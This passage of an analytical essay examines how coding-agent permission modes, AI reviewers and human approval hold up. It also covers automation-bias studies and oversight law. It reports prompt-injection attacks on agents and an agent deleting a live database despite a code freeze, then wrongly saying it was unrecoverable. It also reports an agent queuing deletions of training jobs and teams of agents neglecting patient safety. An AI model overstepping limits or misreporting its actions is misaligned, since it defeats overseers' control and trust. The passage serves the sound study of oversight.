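- sending sensitive data to outsiders
- merging code that no human has approved.

If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

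### What an administrator can lock

Companies can take much of this choice away from their developers. An administrator can remove Claude Code's auto and bypass modes, forbid particular commands, and make the company's permission rules the only ones that apply (Anthropic's *Managed settings*). In Codex, an administrator can limit which sandbox and approval policies people may choose and require automatic review (OpenAI's *Managed configuration*). Companies can also impose command rules on Codex, but those rules may only forbid a command or require a prompt, so they cannot loosen a developer's own settings. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox, which rules out full access (OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*).

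Developers can still change some of the rules their company sets. A "managed default" in Codex is a starting value that the developer can change until the next launch. In Claude Code, developers can add their own allowed commands to the company's list unless the administrator turns on a separate lock. Without that lock, a company could list ten safe commands and a developer could add an eleventh that permits almost anything. Each product's locks apply only to that product.

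The reviewing model's instructions are another input. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that companies can rewrite part of the policy that Codex's reviewer follows, and that individual users can write their own version. The company's version takes precedence, but if there isn't one, a developer can influence what the reviewer treats as dangerous, much as Fox's wording determined what ChatGPT treated as DEI.

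### How often developers say yes

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. If the company counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users refused fell by more than half. Anthropic did not publish how many users or prompts the newer figure was based on.

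Anthropic attributes the pattern to *approval fatigue*, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Developers' settings are consistent with this explanation. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

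Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5% had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had one that allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. These may be shares of all users, in which case almost everyone with a rule had an extremely broad one. They may instead be shares of only those users who had written a rule, in which case about 24% of all users had one that broad.

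OpenAI saw similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" let Codex run every command beginning with "python". They add that some users switch to full access, and that others approve commands they don't understand because they are tired or lack the expertise.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. They may be supervising by watching the work and stopping it when it goes wrong, instead of approving each action. But an agent that doesn't pause for approval also gives its user more to interrupt, and many interruptions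 probably correct a misunderstanding rather than prevent harm. People who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

### Why 97% doesn't prove carelessness

Suppose a developer answers 200 approval prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, or about 17 minutes in total. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, she sees one harmful request and 999 harmless ones in an average five-day week.

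A perfect reviewer in her position would prevent all the harm and still approve 99.9% of the requests, almost the same rate as someone who approved every request without reading it. At the published approval rate of 97%, she would refuse 30 requests a week, but the harmful one might not be among them, since people also refuse actions that are merely unhelpful.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that a high approval rate isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. If most requests are sound, a good reviewer will approve most of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of a sample of requests to go outside the sandbox, a higher rate than the 97% among human users of Claude Code. OpenAI's staff had already approved the requests in the sample, so sound requests were probably overrepresented.

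Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of individual requests but reject 39% of plans, in which Claude proposes a whole course of work. This shows that people can push back when using the same product. But it is weak evidence about danger, because developers often reject a plan to ask for a different design, and a long plan contains many more things to disagree with than a single command.

The developer in the example gets little practice at spotting harmful requests. She sees about one a week, and if she approves it, she may never find out that it was harmful. An investigator at a benefits agency at least has the payslips in the case file.

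### A test with planted commands

To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, an employer needs requests whose correct answer is known in advance. It could mix harmless imitations of dangerous commands in with ordinary ones and count how many the developer refuses. It would also have to count refusals of sound requests, because a developer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but get no work done.

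In a test run by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work in an artificial coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

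The overlap between the two is more informative than the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

With both the classifier and a human checking, 110 commands would still have gone through. The human would have stopped only six that the classifier missed, about 0.6% of the total.

At the testers' rate, the developer in the example would approve about six of every seven harmful requests, catching one roughly every seven weeks. She might do worse on a long day, because testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, since those who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

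The experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. It did not publish how many sound requests the testers or the classifier refused during the study, so the 89% may have come with unnecessary blocks. At the software company Gusto, which uses auto mode, the classifier has refused at least one request in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. That rate is workable, but nobody has published how many of those refusals were justified.

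### Approval by a second model

Having a classifier handle approvals removes most of the interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask the user only three times. OpenAI presents this as an illustrative snapshot and notes that the proportions depend on the task and the settings.

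Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious actions that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Developers had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't describe ordinary use, because the comparison included only flagged sessions.

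How much the classifier adds depends partly on the model it supervises. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the agents against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text that an agent reads, such as a web page, try to hijack it. Three Claude models resisted almost all the attacks even without the classifier, with only 0.09% succeeding on average. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19% of attempts with full access and in about 6% with automatic review, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the gap may have changed since.

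Neither company presents its classifier as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer approved some commands after testers misled it, and that it is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

A developer who no longer sees prompts may also assume the classifier has checked everything. Staff at Central Command reportedly made a similar assumption about Maven when it raised no alert about Minab.

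### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and hosts applications from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission, but about nine days into the project it deleted the application's live database, which held records on some 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it with the service's restore function. He described the episode publicly as it unfolded, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

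Replit had given the agent direct access to the live database, with no separate copy for development and no approval prompt before a destructive command. Lemkin had decided to keep real records in an experimental project, but he had also tried to withdraw permission. He could do so only by instructing the model in the conversation, and the scaffold did not enforce that instruction. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

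Lemkin's case fits Bovens and Zouridis's account of power moving to designers better than it fits the pattern of weighty choices passing to junior staff. Lemkin was in charge of his project and did not loosen any controls, but he lacked one that only the vendor could have built.

A product with more controls can have the same weakness. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier treats a request such as "don't push" as a reason to block the action. But Anthropic warns that the request can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, and recommends a written rule for any restriction that must hold.

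Access also matters when the safeguard works. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier blocked the commands. The account Claude was using evidently had permission to run them, so somebody had earlier decided to grant that permission, perhaps without thinking about agents.

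### Widening the list under delivery pressure

The three steps of the downward path are easy to find in ordinary use of coding agents. With an agent, each further change to a program takes little work. Employers want more changes, and Anthropic advertises auto mode partly by saying that its users at business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. This figure measures activity, and it compares people who adopted auto mode with people who did not, so the adopters may already have been more productive.

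Developers can get more work out of a coding agent by expanding its list of allowed actions, unless an administrator has locked the list. Suppose a feature is due on Friday and the agent stops every few minutes to ask whether it may run a Python script. The developer allows all Python commands, and the agent works through the night. The feature is ready by Friday, but the rule will still apply to next month's task, when the folder may contain a script that connects to the customer database.

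A rule that allows all Python commands helps the developer meet her deadline, but her employer bears most of the risk, because the agent acts with her access to the company's code, data and accounts. The officer who added 1,200 names to the tracking list in Gaza was under similar pressure, with far graver consequences, but he added a definite number. Neither the developer nor her manager can tell from reading the Python rule how many actions it will eventually permit.

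The published evidence for this sequence is incomplete. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures show that broad rules are common, and Gusto says fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. But the figures do not separate junior developers from senior ones or show what targets they were working under. Some of the people with broad rules probably work alone on projects where they risk only their own files, or inside a sealed-off machine where a mistake would do little damage.

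The choice can also move back up from developers to administrators. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through managed settings, so its administrators decided how the company's agents would ask for permission. Anthropic also in effect overrules developers while they use auto mode, which suspends the very broad allow rules they have written, such as one for all Python commands, and restores those rules when they leave the mode.

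Bypass mode most openly leaves the decision to the developer. The first time a developer starts a session with it available, Claude Code shows a prompt to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks, and the prompt doesn't appear again once they accept. This developer is not in a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because they can refuse and keep working in another mode. A developer who approves a harmful command after 200 prompts is much closer to being in one. In both cases, the developer can accept the blame for a deleted customer database but usually has no authority to accept the risk for the company. An administrator who could have disabled bypass mode but didn't has left that decision to the developer.

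## Experiments on whether people and agents catch errors

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. In other studies, people caught a machine's mistakes much more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable.

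### Advice about teachers and crime

In experiments first reported in 2021, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group followed the prediction no more often than the second, contrary to what would be expected if people trust machines too much. A second experiment gave the same result.

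In the second experiment, participants were also more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers later repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias. They did not find the ethnic bias this time, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to it. These comparisons between algorithms and experts can't rule out that people defer too much to both.

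In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers who tried a mock crime-prediction system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these may well reject a faulty recommendation that surprises them but are unlikely to question one that agrees with their prejudices.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

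Evidence from real decisions comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores the risk to the children in each report from 1 to 20. If the program scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

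A technical fault sometimes made the program display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports.

The screeners noticed many reports that the program underrated. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent nearly 60% of the underrated reports for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Their choices look sound, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated reports they investigated and for only 15% of the others.

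Screeners also went against the program even when doing so took effort. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop some reports, but still dropped 34% of these, and 43% of those the program had put in this group by mistake. Polish clerks, who only had to type a reason to change a profile, changed fewer than 4%.

The screeners were worse at spotting false alarms. They showed little sign of noticing when the program had rated a report too high, except among the highest scores. Lavender and the fraud-scoring program in the first section endanger people mainly through false alarms, so the hotline results are less reassuring about those systems than they first appear.

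De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners succeeded. They heard the call themselves, could look up the family's records and had time to do so. They had also learned the job before the program arrived, so a recruit who has always worked with a score might do worse. The study can't separate these explanations because the fault wasn't a planned experiment, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong.

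### Cadets and pathologists

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The results provide some evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and better at judging how far to trust the algorithm.

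The researchers think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The academy selects its cadets, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The cadets are also several years away from working in a targeting room where superiors demand more names.

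Kahn and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, or rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Their example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. An organisation that simply rewards staff for overriding a program would encourage this kind of error.

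Medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds about whether the figure was above the study's 25% cut-off. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

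The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 out of 560 assessments. That figure probably understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. If the AI had contradicted a correct judgment only 100 times, for example, the experts would have abandoned their judgment in 38% of those cases.

Time pressure did not change how often reviewers wrongly gave in to the machine, which stayed at 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. An organisation that tracked only this rate would therefore have missed the damage done by hurrying its reviewers. The numbers are small, and the researchers relied on descriptive statistics for this part of the study.

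### Case assignment in Peru

A field experiment at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, tested what happens when a program takes over a manager's decision altogether, whereas in all the studies above a person receives advice about a single case. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 95 legal analysts working on 1,405 cases against companies in the second half of 2023. The cases had legal deadlines, and the agency had hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a backlog.

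Team managers used to decide which analyst got which case. The agency's new program shuffled the cases among the analysts in each economic sector, chose the most valuable set that each analyst had time for, and drew up a schedule. It did this 100 times and kept the version in which the most cases would finish by the end of December. The researchers randomly chose which analysts received the program's lists and which received cases from their managers. Separately, they randomised which cases came with suggested completion dates.

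| | Managers assigned cases | Program assigned cases |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 39 | 56 |
| Cases | 572 | 833 |
| Finished by 31 December | 44% | 38% |
| Extra chance that a case was complex if an experienced analyst had it | 15 points | 3 points |
| Effect of a suggested date on finishing in time | +5 points | +0.5 points |

After adjusting for differences between analysts and cases, the researchers estimate that the program reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to no effect, and without the adjustments the result is not statistically significant. The agency also cancelled some analysts' lists before work began, leaving 39 of 46 lists in the managers' group and 56 of 58 in the program's group. If the cancelled lists would have gone to slow analysts, the managers' results would look better than they should.

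The managers had information about their staff that the program lacked, such as who wrote well, who knew the case law in a sector and who was reliable under pressure. They gave complex cases to experienced analysts, while the program spread them almost evenly. Nearly all of the program's disadvantage came from complex cases, although the evidence for this is statistically weak.

Some of the managers' advantage didn't depend on private knowledge. The agency had its analysts' years of experience on file and could have included this information in the program, at least for all but the 34 analysts it hadn't yet hired when it ran the program in June. A better program might therefore have closed part of the gap. The managers may also have chosen more carefully than usual, because the experiment left them fewer analysts to assign.

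The suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 points overall. Analysts in Peru faced no penalty in the experiment for ignoring a date, so the result doesn't show that pressure improves work. naviHealth's case managers, by contrast, could lose their jobs for missing a target. Companies appealed about equally often whether or not a case had a date, so there is no sign that analysts rushed the dated cases, although only cases that had progressed far enough could be appealed.

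It is less clear that the dates made analysts more productive, because analysts may have finished the dated cases first and left the others for later. The cleanest test compares analysts who got their lists from the program, some of whom saw dates on every case and others on only half. Those who saw dates on every case did not finish noticeably more cases. The dates seem to have helped mainly where managers assigned the work, but the difference between those analysts and the ones with lists from the program could easily be chance.

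The people whose discretion proved useful in this experiment were middle managers. The result supports keeping decisions with people who know the staff and the work, which is different from passing them to the most junior employee.

### When caseworkers depart from a rule

Officials who are free to override a recommendation may still have to ration their overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can depart from a rule only a limited number of times, because places are scarce and supervisors notice. The caseworker should override when the gain is at least the value of saving that override for later. That value is *W*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *W*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1), where *W*(*t*, *k*) is the expected benefit of having *k* overrides left with *t* decisions remaining, including the present one.

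Suppose a caseworker has one override and two decisions left. The rule is wrong half the time, and overriding it in those cases improves the outcome by 10 points on average. Saving the override for the second decision is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, so the caseworker should use it on the first only for a gain of at least 5. If every gain were ten times as large, the threshold would rise to 50 and the caseworker would override just as often. How often the caseworker overrides depends on how the gains are distributed. It is better to wait if a few rare cases bring enormous gains, and to override early and routinely if the gains are all fairly similar.

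The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. They made these decisions without algorithmic advice. The researchers reconstructed the caseworkers' usual rule from 34 facts about each household and counted every departure from it as an override.

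When more people than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to override the rule by sending a household to a shelter. The odds of such an override fell by 19% for an increase of 4.4 exits (one standard deviation). The odds of an override into transitional housing rose by about 10%, though this result is weaker. The total number of overrides hardly changed, so the free places affected the direction of overrides more than their frequency.

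Overrides were also more common on Mondays, with odds 24% higher than on other weekdays, and early in the fiscal year, with odds 41% lower in December than in October. This pattern is consistent with caseworkers using up a limited budget early. But households that had waited over the weekend may also have had more unusual problems, and Pokharel and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

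An override rate can thus reflect how many places are free as well as how good the recommendations are. A caseworker who thinks a household needs transitional housing may follow the rule and send it to a shelter because no other place is free. An agency that counted this as agreement would overestimate its program's accuracy.

In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors. Inspectors whose work was more automated felt they had less discretion. They also enforced rules more strictly and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, took more account of the opinions of others, such as colleagues.

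Inspectors' loss of perceived freedom did not explain the change in how they worked. Software can apparently change inspectors' habits in some other way, perhaps by showing them the rules at every step. The survey relied largely on inspectors' own reports and did not test whether their decisions became more accurate.

### Teams of AI agents

Organisations can also split the checking among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

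In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

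The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor guide to how a team would do on another.

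The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists first studied it in bystanders at emergencies. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and when they found that it was missing patients, they tried to fix it less often. These differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. On the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

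The researchers then tried several remedies:

- Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models, but not reliably elsewhere.
- Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap.
- Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models.
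- Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager was the most reliable remedy.

A safety lead is assigned to check the whole system and has the power to change it. Colleen Taylor, the Australian compliance officer who warned about false debts, had taken on the checking without having that power. The parallel is only suggestive, since AI agents aren't employees and may ignore a problem for different reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to judge from the transcripts whether an agent had checked or deflected a problem. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one, although the two goals conflicted and a hospital might want a different balance.

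### Pressures the experiments leave out

The judgment of people handling individual cases was most useful in Allegheny County and Peru, where they had information that the program lacked or had got wrong, and could act on it. Many of the operators in earlier sections had much less information or time. B., for example, said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If they are right, Lavender is more comparable to the Allegheny County hotline, although the hotline's screeners had no superior shouting for more investigations.

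Participants in these studies accepted or rejected advice, assigned cases or built a program to a fixed specification. None could lower a cut-off, lengthen a list of targets or rewrite a prompt. The studies therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether a reviewer catches an error, but almost none about whether an operator under pressure will create thousands of new errors, which is the third step of the downward path. The evidence for that step still comes from testimony, leaked documents and court records.

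Reviewers in the human studies also faced no threat to their jobs. The pathology experiment added time pressure, but nobody risked dismissal for working slowly. Most of the tests were short, whereas Claude Code users may answer approval prompts for months.

A benefits agency could test, without harming anyone, whether rewarding analysts for the number of cases they flag changes the cut-off they choose. It could give them old fraud cases whose outcomes it already knows and let them set the cut-off for flagging a case. Half would earn a bonus for the number of cases they flagged and half for the share they got right. The difference between the two groups' cut-offs would measure the effect of the activity metric alone. The agency could also require some analysts in each group to get a colleague's agreement before lowering the cut-off, to see whether the colleague restrains them or merely signs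 off.

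## Who should be allowed to change what

A *permission structure* is a set of rules about who may change which input, within what limits, with whose agreement, and what record must be kept. A simple example is a rule that an analyst may lower a cut-off only with a colleague's agreement. European and American rules on automated systems mostly concern the person who reviews a system's output, not the person who changes its inputs. Computer scientists have designed detailed limits on what an AI agent may do, but many of those limits apply to one action at a time.

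### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists four requirements for overseers: they must know what the system can and cannot do, read its results accurately, guard against automation bias, and have the power to reject a result or halt the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

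The European Commission's *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Paragraph 5 waives this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of such systems, so the exception could be large.

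These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponing them came into force six days earlier. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

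Regulators may find the duties hard to enforce. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present, and that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that a clerk with 60 interviews that day would press it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) also treats oversight as depending on staff and their working conditions as well as on technical design.

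Neither article specifies who may change a cut-off, but Article 26 requires organisations to follow the maker's instructions for use, which could set a number or a range. If the instructions don't, an analyst could lower the cut-off from 90 to 75 and the agency could still comply with both articles, as long as trained staff can override each resulting suspension.

### When a score counts as the decision

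The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ, a German court asked whether SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision, even though it was the bank that had refused the loan.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases" (Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). It also saw a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because people are entitled to an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision, and a bank that buys a score may be unable to give one.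 Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read the GDPR rule as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption applied.

The ruling means an organisation cannot avoid the GDPR rule just by having an employee sign off on each score. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score, so courts will need evidence of what staff do. That evidence can be ambiguous. Polish clerks accepted nearly every profile their computer proposed, which looks like drawing strongly on a score, but they had also chosen most of the answers used to produce those profiles.

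The judgment places responsibility on the company that produces the score. But the bank presumably chose the cutoff below which it refuses a loan, and the judgment does not settle who inside a bank may change that cutoff.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing, and it requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior Pentagon officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before troops receive them.

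Software that only recommends targets largely falls outside this review, because a person still selects the target. But the general duty about human judgment could apply to recommendation software built into a weapon, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes pointing out and ranking potential targets. A separate planning program such as Maven is harder to describe as a weapon. The directive sets no minimum time for each decision and no limit on how many targets an officer may approve in a day.

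### Green's objection and the replies

Many oversight rules rest on the assumption that a person can catch a program's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) found little evidence for this. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that people are bad at judging when a program is wrong. Police in London believed that facial-recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. Freedom to override can also do harm, since American judges have often used it to detain defendants whom a program recommended releasing.

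Green worries more that the promise of human oversight makes a bad system seem acceptable. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a faulty facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system. Green thinks an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

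He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that the planned human checks work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

One reply is that the evidence is less one-sided than Green suggests. He acknowledges that screeners at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline corrected many wrong scores, and the experiments in the previous section also had mixed results. Others accept much of his evidence but try to improve oversight rather than replace it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) discusses his survey and examines what makes oversight effective, on the premise that involving a person has to improve something. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) cites the researcher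 Enqvist, who holds that organisations must design overseers' mandates and working conditions carefully.

Green expects better training and design to help somewhat, so the main disagreement is about the burden of proof. He wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. That requirement seems right for systems that can take away someone's income, because an agency can test oversight cheaply on old cases.

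His proposal is weaker on what happens after approval. It includes continued monitoring, but the public vote is on whether to adopt an algorithm. Meta was already using its comment classifier when it lowered the cut-off, and naviHealth was already using its predictions when it tightened the target for case managers. An elected body that had approved either system would have had no say in those changes unless the changes also needed approval.

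### Least privilege and delegated authority

Software can enforce some limits without relying on anyone's attention. Under a passage in the AI Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems should have built-in constraints that they cannot override. Security engineers have long followed the principle of *least privilege*, giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that drafts letters to benefit claimants needs permission to read their files but not to suspend their payments.

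An agent also has to prove whose permission it is using. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards by which people already let a calendar app read their airline bookings. The agent would carry three digital certificates, or tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its limitations.
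- The delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when.

A benefits database could then check the tokens before accepting a change, and an auditor could trace the change to a person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly separates ownership of an agent from temporary delegation. The owner stays responsible for the agent, while the delegation expires on a set date unless the owner revokes it earlier.

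South and colleagues warn against relying on limits written in plain language. A model may misinterpret a phrase such as "sensitive data", and an attacker may trick it into ignoring the limit. South and colleagues recommend formal rules about which files, databases and tools an agent can reach. A language model may help write these rules from a person's plain instructions, but the person should check them before they take effect. Replit's agent ignored a code freeze that was stated in plain language and not enforced by any formal rule.

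A valid token proves that someone delegated a power, but not that the delegator should have had it. If an agency lets every analyst edit the cut-off, an analyst's agent can also edit it with a valid token.

As agents pass more work to other agents, permissions have more opportunities to spread. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends that an agent delegating part of a task grant only the permissions needed for that part. Separate "meta-permissions" would control which permissions an agent may grant to others. In high-stakes fields, access would last only as long as the immediate task and might also need a person's approval.

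Tomašev and colleagues also want organisations to write their permission rules as code, so that they can keep old versions, audit the rules and test whether many small permissions add up to something unsafe. They note that somebody can disguise a harmful project by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks. They did not test their proposed framework. They expect its checks to take time and money, and warn of approval fatigue.

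### Permission rules in Progent

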